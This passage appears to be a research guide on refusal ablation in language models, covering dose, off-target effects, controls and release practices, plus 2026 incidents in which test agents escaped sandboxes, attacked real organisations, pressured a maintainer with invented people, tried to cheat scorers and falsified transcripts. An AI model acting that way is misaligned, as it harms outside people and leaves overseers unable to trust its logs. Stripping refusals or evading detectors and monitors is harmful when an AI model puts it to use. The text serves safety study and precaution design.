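The gain partly depends on how strongly the team injected the concepts. In most of their experiments they used an injection twice as strong, but the ablated model lost coherence at higher strengths, so they compared the two versions at a lower one. This put the unaltered model at a disadvantage. At the usual strength it detected about 38% of concepts, still with no false alarms. If each version is judged at the strength the team chose for it, ablation raised detection by about 26 points instead of 53. (The strength of the injection is separate from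 the dose of ablation, which is how far the researchers weaken refusal.)

Macar and colleagues also checked whether ablation had created the ability or uncovered it. In the unaltered model, they found internal features that push it to answer "no" and become less active when a concept is injected. These features behaved much the same after ablation, which suggests the ability was already there. But some of the signals that feed into them became less linked to detection, and the team thinks ablation may have given the model other ways to reach the same answer.

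The experiment did not need a permanently altered model, because the team suppressed refusal while the model was running. Even so, they link to a public copy of the ablated model. Their ethics statement acknowledges that others could use ablation to bypass refusals and recommends "separating interpretability analyses from intervention artifacts". They do not explain how publishing the weights fits this advice. The added risk is probably small, since altered versions of newer and more capable models such as Gemma-4-31B are also public. But other researchers could have repeated the experiment without the altered weights, because the team had also published its code.

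### Strength, extent and duration

The phrase "minimum effective dose" comes from medicine. The dose of a refusal ablation depends on three things:

- **Strength:** how much of the refusal pattern the researcher suppresses.
- **Extent:** how much of the model the intervention affects, and on which subjects it weakens refusal.
- **Duration:** whether the change lasts for one answer, for a whole experiment or permanently.

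An intervention can be small in one respect and large in another. Cracken's change to Kimi K2 was meant to weaken refusals only for cybersecurity requests, but it was permanent. Macar's ablation was temporary, at least until the team posted the weights, but it affected every layer of the model.

A small dose is safer because it leaves more of the model's refusals in place. As with Cracken's narrow change, this limits casual misuse but does little to stop someone who steals the model. A small dose matters less when the experiment itself is harmless. Macar's team asked the model about injected thoughts of bread and orchids, which carried hardly any risk at any dose.

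Using the smallest intervention also has a scientific benefit, even on a perfectly isolated machine. A stronger intervention is more likely to have off-target effects, which make the result harder to interpret. If the ablated model reports more injected concepts, the cause may be that it no longer denies having thoughts, or that the ablation disturbed something else. For harmless experiments like these, this scientific reason matters more than safety.

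### What "minimum effective dose" means in the paper

For the main Gemma result, the team used an automated search to tune the ablation separately in different parts of the model, scoring each attempt by how harmful and how coherent the answers to harmful requests were. They used what they call a "minimum effective dose" only in an appendix, where they repeated the experiment with a simpler ablation on five models, including Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they tried several strengths and chose the smallest at which it complied with at least 30% of ten harmful requests.

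"Effective" here means effective at weakening refusal. The team did not look for the smallest dose that improved detection, which a researcher studying introspection would want to know. A smaller dose might have been enough. They also report only one dose for each model, so their results do not show how detection changes with dose.

Ten requests are too few to measure refusal well. If a model complies with three out of ten, its true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. Two models at their "minimum" doses may therefore have lost very different amounts of refusal.

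The smaller doses still had a clear effect in most of the models. In the most favourable settings, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates grew by 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B and 58.2 in Gemma. The average gains at the lower injection strength ranged from almost nothing in OLMo to 32.9 points in Gemma.

Gemma's 58.2-point gain is larger than its 45.7-point gain from the carefully tuned ablation, with the concept injected at the same place and strength. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because in the five-model experiment the team used 50 concepts instead of 500 and estimated detection from how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". But there is no sign in these results that the careful tuning was necessary.

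### Off-target effects where there is nothing to refuse

The best way to look for off-target effects is to use a task that the original model never refuses, because any change in the answers then can't be due to the loss of refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave ablated and unaltered versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model the same briefings on 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks, and asked whether each company's share price would rise or fall. The unaltered models made 10,800 decisions and never refused.

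The ablated models were more optimistic than the originals, predicting a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at the task, so a better understanding of the market doesn't explain the difference. A rising market alone doesn't explain it either, because both versions saw the same market and the difference also appeared in weeks when it fell.

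Other changes were less consistent. The ablated Qwen became more confident in its decisions, while the ablated Gemma became very slightly less confident. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they had to argue against their own decision. Fafuła predicted the increase in optimism before collecting the data but chose the list of uncertainty words afterwards, so the drop in those words is weaker evidence.

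The study is an independent researcher's draft about one task in one language, and all the ablated models came from the same uploader. The ablated models refused at most 17% of a handful of sensitive requests, so Fafuła tested only strong ablation. His results show that ablation can change how a model makes decisions, but not whether weaker ablation would have a smaller effect.

He also had to discard a full set of results because a configuration file supplied with the ablated Gemma had garbled the instructions the model received. He ran that part of the experiment again with the original file. In an earlier pilot, he had compared two models that were compressed in different ways, and the result for confidence did not hold up in the main study. Researchers who download somebody else's ablated model can easily mistake faults like these for off-target effects.

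### Two kinds of introspection, with opposite results

Ablation can also damage the ability a researcher wants to study. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, manipulated ten open-weight models into giving harmful answers and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" They measured how well each model recognised the manipulation with what they call the recognition gap:

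Recognition gap = share of normal answers the model claims as intended − share of manipulated answers it claims as intended

A model that claimed all its normal answers and none of the manipulated ones would have a gap of 100 points. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 74.1 points. Nguyen and colleagues then ablated refusal in six of the models, and the gap fell to nearly zero in all of them.

One of the six was Gemma 3 27B, the model whose introspection Macar's team had found improved with ablation. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Refusal training may teach a model to deny having thoughts, making it worse at reporting injected concepts. But a model may also recognise a manipulated answer because it would normally refuse to give it, and ablation removes that clue. A researcher who used the ablated Gemma to study introspection in general could reach opposite conclusions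 depending on which task they used.

### Random-direction controls

Suppressing any direction in a model's activations might change its behaviour. To test whether an effect comes from suppressing refusal in particular, researchers can repeat the experiment with a random direction in place of the refusal direction. If the effect is just as large, removing refusal probably doesn't explain it.

In Macar's five-model experiment, suppressing a random direction to the same degree did not improve detection in most settings, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the gains from suppressing refusal. The experiment doesn't show exactly how refusal reduces detection.

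Nguyen and colleagues' results were more mixed. In four of the six models, random directions also narrowed the recognition gap, and in Qwen3-14B one narrowed it about as much as the refusal direction did. The result was clearest in Gemma 3 27B, because random directions barely changed its gap. Without the control, the team would have attributed too much of the effect to refusal in the smaller models. Fafuła reports no such control, so another edit of similar size might have made his models just as optimistic.

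Random directions are a fairer comparison if they disturb the model's ordinary output as much as the refusal direction does. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) made this comparison in eight models in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They found that refusal rose and fell steadily with the strength of the intervention, and by more than random directions could explain.

### Why general tests can miss the damage

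Several studies have found that ablation reduces general ability only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, stayed within 2.1% of the originals. In the 42 main models that Young altered, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Arditi's team also found mostly small changes.

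These findings are compatible with Fafuła's. A model can keep its general knowledge and still give more optimistic answers about share prices. Nguyen and colleagues found that ablation removed nearly all of the recognition gap and left general knowledge almost intact in the same models. A good score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that ablation changed only refusal.

Some researchers instead limit how far an ablated model's output may move from the original's on harmless requests. Young used a common measure of this, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the first piece of text in each answer:

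D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model begins its answer with the piece of text x, q(x) is the same probability for the altered model, and the sum covers every possible x. D is zero if the two models give every x the same probability, and it rises as their probabilities diverge.

Young considered only edits that stayed under a fixed limit on D, but some of these edits still caused serious losses. Two models altered with his corrected removal method lost an average of 21.4 and 8.1 points across the five tests. The worse of the two, Gemma-4-31B, lost 53 points on one programming test. A model can start its answer normally and still write code that doesn't work.

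Across 56 altered models, D had almost no correlation with the change in ability (−0.03). This may be partly because Young had already excluded edits with a high D, which left little variation. A measure covering whole answers correlated more strongly (−0.48), but still too weakly to replace direct tests. A researcher who wants to limit off-target effects should test the behaviour that matters to the study and use divergence only as an early warning.

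### An illustrative dose ladder

None of these studies states "minimum effective dose" as a safety rule. Macar's team uses the phrase for a method of choosing ablation strength and gives no safety reason for it. A researcher could turn the idea into a rule by deciding what effect is required, then raising the dose in steps and stopping at the lowest dose that produces it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether refusal training suppresses detection of injected concepts. Before starting, she decides that the detection rate must be at least 40 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, and that the false-alarm rate must not exceed 5%. The figures below are invented.

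| Dose | Detection | False alarms | Difference | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0% | 11 points | 92 of 100 |
| Low | 20% | 0% | 20 points | Not measured |
| Medium | 46% | 3% | 43 points | 61 of 100 |
| High | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |

She stops at the medium dose and reports that the model still refuses 61 of 100 harmful requests. The low dose also improved detection, but by less than she had required. If she had set the requirement after seeing the results, she could have justified almost any dose.

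She should then repeat the medium dose with new concepts, because the first dose to meet the requirement may have done so by luck. Repeating the test with a random direction of the same size would show whether the improvement depends on refusal. She could also test the model on an unrelated task, as Fafuła did. If even the highest planned dose failed to meet the requirement, she would report that and not raise the dose further.

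Measuring how often the model still refuses may be the riskiest part of this study, because it is the only part that uses harmful requests. The researcher therefore does it only for the original model and at the chosen dose. Ten requests would produce less harmful text than 100 but give a much less precise estimate. With 61 refusals out of 100, the true rate is probably between 51% and 70%.

How she counts refusals also matters. In Young's audit, a search for set phrases near the start of each answer agreed with the automatic judge on average, but for individual models the two differed by about 7 points in either direction. A small difference between two doses is therefore not reliable evidence that one leaves more refusal than the other.

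A researcher who stops early loses evidence. If detection kept rising with stronger ablation, that would strengthen the case that refusal suppresses it, and if detection fell, she would learn where the damage begins. When the ablation is temporary and the questions are harmless, that evidence is probably worth the small extra risk. Stopping early makes more sense for an agent that can act on a network, or for weights that the researcher intends to keep or share.

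### When researchers can avoid ablation

The simplest alternative is to change the prompt. Macar and colleagues describe a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which prompting a Qwen model with accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection of injected concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%. The study used a somewhat different injection method, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma. But changing the prompt is easy to try first and doesn't create an altered model.

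Base models have not had refusal training, but they are unsuitable for studying the detection of injected concepts because they cannot tell injection trials from ordinary ones. The developer of OLMo-3.1-32B has published versions from several stages of training, and the ability first appeared after direct preference optimization. Macar's team therefore needed a model that had been through the later stages of training. They could still study most of the internal mechanism in the unaltered Gemma, which detected enough concepts at the usual injection strength.

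A researcher can also target the denial of thoughts and leave other refusals alone. Macar's team fine-tuned five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers to prefer answers that affirmed internal states over ones that denied them. The most reliable version taught the models to say that something in them plays a role similar to a feeling, and it improved detection in all five at the lower injection strength. Teaching them to sound emotional mostly produced false alarms, so content seems to matter more than tone. This fine-tuning tests the team's suspicion more directly than ablation does, but they report its effect on detection and not on how the models respond to harmful requests.

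Their most successful alternative was a trained bias vector, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's activity in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms, a larger gain than ablation gave. They also measured its side effects on Gemma:

| Test | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
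| Complied fully with jailbreak prompts | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Refused jailbreak prompts | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Admitted using a hint on general-knowledge questions | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| Admitted using a hint on graduate-level science questions | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| Recognised answers it had not written | 36.3% | 16.1% |

The change in compliance with the 500 jailbreak prompts is small enough to be due to chance. But the test was not very sensitive, because the unaltered model refused only 10% of the prompts. On ordinary harmful requests, the team says the model consistently refused with or without the vector, but it reports the length of the answers rather than a refusal rate. The vector probably weakens refusal much less than ablation does, but a test on requests that Gemma normally refuses would have been more convincing.

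The vector had larger effects elsewhere. The model became less likely to admit that a hint had changed its answer, and worse at recognising text it had not written. Its answers in these tests were also roughly half as long. Macar's team thinks this happened because they trained the vector on short, confident answers. The vector is therefore a safer way to improve detection, but a poor way to study honesty or self-knowledge more broadly.

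The team trained the vector to give the right answer to the question they were asking, so the result shows how much training can improve detection. It doesn't show that refusal was suppressing detection. Ablation or the fine-tuning against denial is more useful for testing that.

Other ways of training introspection can also weaken safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to recognise manipulated answers, and all those with at least eight billion parameters got better at it. But most of the nine also became easier to manipulate, and attack success rates rose by up to 28.6 percentage points. This happened even though the training rewarded only correct answers to the follow-up question, not compliance with harmful requests. Researchers who replace ablation with training should therefore check refusals just as carefully.

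### When a small dose gives the wrong answer

A minimal intervention is unsuitable for estimating worst-case risk, because an adversary has no reason to stop there. This is why OpenAI removed nearly all refusals from gpt-oss before testing its dangerous capabilities.

Young's audit shows how limiting the strength of an intervention can mislead. The public versions that refused less often than his own also differed more from the original models in their output, with little loss of ability. Young therefore treats his refusal rates as an upper bound on the refusals that remain after ablation. Someone who took them as the worst case would overestimate the safeguards.

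The strongest intervention doesn't necessarily produce the most dangerous model, because a badly damaged model may comply with everything but be of little use to a criminal. Young cites a study in which ablation raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. An evaluator needs to find the altered model most capable of causing harm, which means measuring both compliance and ability at several intervention strengths.

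Macar and colleagues warn that introspection might help models deceive people, and that a model may notice when researchers alter its internal activity. To assess the worst case, someone worried about this needs to know the highest detection rate that any method can produce, which minimal ablation would understate. A researcher who only wants to know whether refusal training suppresses detection needs just enough ablation to show the difference.

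## Restricted compute and the test incidents of 2026

Researchers who need the most dangerous version of a model cannot reduce the risk by altering it less, but they can run it on restricted compute, which controls who can start the model, what it can access, what can leave the machine, and who monitors it.

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. All three were running capable models with some safeguards off, so their reports are useful evidence of how restricted compute fails, although none of the tests was a refusal-ablation study.

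### The four limits

Restricting who can start an altered model, or open the file that contains it, protects against theft and casual misuse but does little to restrain an agent once it is running. Only a small number of OpenAI staff could use the research model that did most of the damage in July.

Network isolation limits what the model can reach. Complete isolation is simple in principle, but researchers usually need to install software or fetch data, and each connection they allow may give the model a route to other systems. For example, a machine with no direct internet access can still reach the internet through a connected machine that has it.

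Limits on copying have to cover small files as well as large ones. An altered model with eight billion parameters normally takes up about 16 gigabytes, so copying it might trigger an alarm for large transfers. A direction vector, which is enough to recreate the altered model from a public one, may take up only a few kilobytes, too little to trigger such an alarm.

The people watching need records that the model cannot change, and the authority to stop a run.

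### Which safeguards were off

The three organisations had switched off different things. Classifiers here are the separate filters that screen requests and answers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Weakened for cybersecurity | Intact | No weakening reported |
| Classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked, except through a service for installing software | Supposed to be blocked, but open by mistake | Deliberately open |
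| Real targets | Hugging Face and accounts on other services | Three organisations | Mainly an open-source project and its maintainers |
| Time until the tester noticed | Nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began | About three months for the earliest case | About three days |

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the models involved had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", but did not explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that its models had their usual safety training and were not helpful-only versions. AISI's *Incident Report* mentions only disabled classifiers, and its remarks about models with "alignment training" suggest that the refusals were intact.

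Trained refusals are no substitute for isolation, because Anthropic's models had them and still broke into three organisations. OpenAI reports no comparable run with refusals intact, so it is unknown how much the weakened refusals contributed to its incident. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

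### How the isolation failed

OpenAI had the most elaborate isolation of the three. Its agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and could not contact the internet directly, but they shared an internal software installation service that could. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first got online through flaws in this service on 26 May, during training. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but agents were online again by 8 July.

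The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they used the same service to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

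One shared service had undermined two barriers at once. Suppose each of two barriers fails in one test out of 100. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in one test out of 10,000. If both barriers depend on the same service, a single flaw can defeat them together, and both may fail in as many as one test out of 100.

Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran the environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected. In the most serious case, agents obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data from a real company. In another, an agent published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine beforehand would probably have revealed the connection.

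AISI deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from its internal systems, and none of them tried to break out. The sandbox did not protect the strangers the agents contacted over the open connection.

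Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs and found six that broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in 12. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic reviewed many kinds of test and AISI repeated a difficult one with open internet access. Still, running only a few tests is not much protection if the conditions are bad. If every run carried AISI's rate of risk independently, the chance of at least one incident in 20 runs would be:

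1 − (1 − 10/122)²⁰ ≈ 82%

At Anthropic's rate it would be less than 0.1%.

### Warnings and monitoring

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alarm led responders to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later, while the leaders of the response still did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

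OpenAI's alarms worked at least in part, but the people who saw the early signs did not recognise how serious they were or report them to someone who would stop the tests. A small laboratory can avoid some of these failures by deciding beforehand which events will automatically end a run.

Both companies also had better monitoring elsewhere. OpenAI used automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning during much of their training and in most internal coding work, but did not run them on these tests. Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April, but later admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have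 caught the incidents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible but possibly too favourable, because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and knew what to look for.

The records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the falsification attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two reports may describe different records, but either way, a team running an agent should keep its network logs on a separate machine. AISI discovered its incident from unusual network traffic and examined the transcripts only afterwards.

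### Instructions and impossible tasks

In all three cases, some of the agents were working on tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real one. AISI found that errors in its instructions had made some agents treat the challenge as impossible within the rules. But other agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed, so checking that a task is solvable will not prevent every incident.

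Anthropic's instructions also made matters worse by telling the models that they had no internet access, which made real systems look like part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had probably reached a real company but continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it found that its target was real.

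Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The new wording takes no extra work and avoids misleading the model, but it works only if the model obeys. Obedience is a particularly weak safeguard in ablation research, because ablation may affect more than refusal.

### Simulated environments

In September 2026 AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in full simulation, where everything the agent can attack is part of the exercise. Evaluators can therefore learn about the model from an attack on the wrong target without anyone being harmed. In the July tests, by contrast, the outcome depended partly on whether a volunteer recognised malicious code.

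Anthropic's agents had fictional companies to attack, but their machines were connected to the real internet, so this was not a simulation.

Anthropic later used a stricter form of simulation, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which no commands ran and a second language model made up their results. Anthropic used it to test a model it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In the simulation, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies, so running the experiment on the live internet would have been reckless. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

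Made-up results can be used to study what a model tries to do, but they cannot show whether an attack would really work. Measuring a model's hacking ability requires real software on an isolated network. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a simulation, or mistake a real environment for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did with the internet.

### What the organisations changed

After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It now runs high-risk code in stronger sandboxes and restricts network access separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding group of machines. It also isolates, restricts or replaces the services that agents can still reach. It requires monitoring of written reasoning in tests and reinforcement learning that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe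 alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- block internet access by default and check the block before every evaluation
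- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision
- confirm that the tasks are solvable
- state which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor each run as it happens

AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its simulated networks. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test.

Blocking an action before it runs matters most when the harm is quick. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have 30 minutes to investigate, so an agent could continue for about an hour. Anthropic's malicious package was online for roughly that long. A one-hour response would have been far more useful at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised program to control over several groups of machines.

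There is less independent evidence on whether the changes work. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox. It found that models had used faulty settings, but without compromising outside systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Those checks now include a faulty hacking challenge with no permitted solution, but Anthropic says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to detect. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

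### What a small team needs for a chat model

Much of this does not apply to a small team studying an altered chat model that has no tools. The model cannot scan a network or contact a stranger, however long it runs, and an impossible question only produces a bad answer. The team has to worry more about what people do with the model.

| | Altered chat model without tools | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The main protection against misuse | Useful, but does not restrain the agent |
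| What it can reach | Isolation mainly keeps outsiders away from the weights | Isolation also protects outsiders from the agent |
| What can leave | Weights, direction vectors and harmful answers | Also attacks, and any data or passwords the agent finds |
| Who watches | Someone who reviews access and requests | A live monitor that can stop the run |

Filters matter for chat models too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off in contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. A small team running its own altered model usually has no such filter, so it relies on choosing its users carefully and logging their requests.

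A team studying a small model can reasonably use one machine and disconnect it from the internet after installing the software and the original weights. Each researcher has a separate account, and the altered files stay on an encrypted disk that no automatic backup copies elsewhere. The team exports only scores, and somebody checks the files first. Large models usually need rented machines, where the team has to restrict outgoing connections and do its own test of the restriction. Anthropic's experience with Irregular is a good reason not to rely on a provider's assurance.

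The team also has to check that the model has no tools. A web-search feature or a program that carries out the model's commands turns it into an agent. Even an ordinary programming test can cause trouble, because the testing software normally runs the code the model writes. Young gave his altered models such a test. Anyone doing the same should run that code in a separate sandbox with no access to the network or the altered weights.

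## How the precautions compare across published studies

Researchers who weaken refusal usually tell readers which artifacts they released, but seldom how they protected the altered model while they worked on it. The table below compares 11 studies. Seven are the cases from earlier sections. The other four are papers from 2026 that weaken refusal in at least one model and include a statement on ethics, impact or release:

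- Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how the wording of refusals changes in a Gemma model with nine billion parameters.
- Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, built a detector that hosting platforms could use to find ablated models, and then trained a model to evade it.
- Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, ablated three coding models so that they would insert a well-known security flaw into safe programs. Developers could use the results to train software that finds such flaws.
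- David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, compared ways of getting small models to help with authorised security work.

The 11 studies are not a representative sample. The earlier cases include some unusually well-documented decisions, and the second group excludes papers with no statement about release. "Not stated" means only that the paper does not mention the precaution, since a team may take one without describing it.

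| Study | Change to the model | Altered weights | Code and method | Model's answers | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen's team, Llama 2-Chat | Permanent | Withheld | General approach only | A selection printed | Prevent misuse and imitation |
| Arditi's team, refusal direction | Temporary and permanent | Apparently not public | Public | Rates and examples | Little added risk |
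| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Permanent | Withheld | Outline only | Test scores | Openness about tests outweighs the help to adversaries |
| FAR.AI, Safety Gap Toolkit | Permanent | Not stated | Public | Rates and a few short examples | Common tests and stronger safeguards |
| Cracken, Kimi K2 | Permanent | Withheld | Code promised | Refusal rates | Transparency without enabling misuse |
| Young, ten models | Permanent | 36 public, 5 gated, 5 withheld | Public | Labels only | Comparable models already public |
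| Macar's team, introspection | Temporary; one experiment used the smallest effective strength | Public copy linked | Public | Mostly harmless task | Not stated for the weights |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Temporary; four strengths | None needed | Public | Sample refusals printed | Public model and standard method |
| Hurtado | Permanent | Withheld | Recipe printed, code on request | Totals only | Value to defenders |
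| Carleo and colleagues | Permanent | On request, for academics | Test code public, removal scripts withheld | Totals only | Technique already public |
| David and Gervais | Temporary and permanent; several strengths | Withheld | Release planned | Harmful answers removed | Method is open to misuse |

### Private weights, public methods

Five of the 11 teams withheld all their altered weights, and Carleo's team offers its own only to academics who apply. Young released most of his, and Macar's team linked to a public copy. Of the remaining three, Arditi's team and FAR.AI don't seem to have published any, and Khindkar and Povarova didn't need to make an altered file.

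Teams were much more willing to share their methods than their altered weights. Five have published code that weakens refusal, and Cracken and the *Ablating Safety* team plan to. Six teams restrict access to all their permanently altered weights, but four of them have published, or plan to publish, enough for a skilled reader to make similar ones. Only Lermen's team and OpenAI withheld both the weights and the details needed to repeat the work closely.

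The most common reason given for publishing is some version of the marginal-risk argument. Lermen's, Arditi's and Carleo's teams, Young, and Khindkar and Povarova all point out that the method or comparable models were already public. Young had made the same argument in an earlier paper, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), noting that all four removal tools he tested were already available.

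Hurtado argues that an attacker would need full control of a model's weights to use his evasion method, and that publishing a reproducible detector with a documented weakness is worth the small amount of help it gives attackers. He explicitly declines to justify publication by citing the thousands of ablated models already online, because his method is new.

The first point is weak, because the detector is supposed to catch people who upload altered models, and all of them control the weights. The second is more persuasive, because a platform that trusted the detector without knowing its weakness would miss deliberately disguised models. But Hurtado could have reported that evasion works without printing the training recipe. The practical risk may still be small, since he demonstrated evasion on only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

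### Storage and access

None of the six teams that restrict access to their altered weights describes in detail how it protects the files from theft. Lermen's team and Cracken mention security only in general terms. Hurtado names the workstation he used. Carleo and colleagues altered their models on a rented cloud service and ran them on an ordinary laptop. Neither Hurtado nor Carleo's team explains who else could use these machines or whether the files were encrypted.

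Teams have some reason not to publish their full security arrangements, because the details could help a thief. But they could safely state, for example, that two people have access and that the disk is encrypted. Neither Hurtado nor David and Gervais mention any plan to delete their altered models either, though deletion would be the simplest protection once the results are final.

A temporary intervention avoids much of this problem, and more studies could probably use one. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared ten models, weakening refusals only while each model ran. They gave every model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and found that safety training based on refusals alone was the most fragile. Young had to make files because he was testing permanent edits, but researchers who only want to know which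 models lose their refusals most easily often don't need to.

### How the studies report dose

David and Gervais show why it helps to report results for more than one ablation strength. They tried four strengths of temporary ablation on a small Qwen model. The original model scored 0.60 out of 1 on security tasks, and none of the four strengths raised that score. They also tested six harmful requests unrelated to the authorised work. The number the model complied with rose from none to all six at the second-highest strength, then fell to four at the highest. A team that had tested only one strength might have assumed that another would work better.

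Khindkar and Povarova also used four strengths, but they did not try to weaken refusal in their main experiment. They asked the model to reveal its hidden instructions, which it normally declines to do, and added to its internal activity a pattern associated with harmful requests. As they increased the strength, phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 texts. Random patterns of the same size produced 1.1 to 2.2.

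The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so its wording could be studied with most of its refusals in place. A separate experiment did weaken refusal, lowering the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 55%.

How much refusals are weakened matters more when people intend to use the altered model in their daily work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) covers a case where a model's safety training interferes with court work. Ablation stopped the model from refusing harmless requests in a standard test, but it also raised the success rate of attacks with harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%. The paper describes this increase as tunable. If so, a court could accept a few unnecessary refusals to keep more of the useful ones.

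### Do stricter precautions go with more dangerous models?

Model capability poorly explains which models the teams withheld. OpenAI and Cracken withheld the two largest, with about 120 billion and a trillion parameters, but Hurtado also withheld a model with 1.5 billion, and David and Gervais withheld altered versions of models with three billion or fewer. Young published altered versions of Gemma-4-31B, and Macar's team linked to one of Gemma 3 27B. Either of these would be more useful to somebody seeking help with a crime than the small models that other teams kept private.

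The teams with small models may have withheld them because doing so would barely hinder other researchers. Few need a particular altered model of that size, and those who do can make one themselves.

The field of research fits the pattern better. All three interpretability teams (Arditi's, Macar's, and Khindkar and Povarova) published their code, while none of the three security teams (Cracken, Carleo's, and David and Gervais) made altered weights public. If field made no difference, the chance that all three interpretability studies would be among the five with public code is:

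5/11 × 4/10 × 3/9 ≈ 6%

This is weak evidence, particularly since the grouping came after the decisions were known. But a plausible explanation is that interpretability researchers want others to rerun their experiments and can often ask the model harmless questions, while in security research the altered model's ordinary output may be useful to an attacker.

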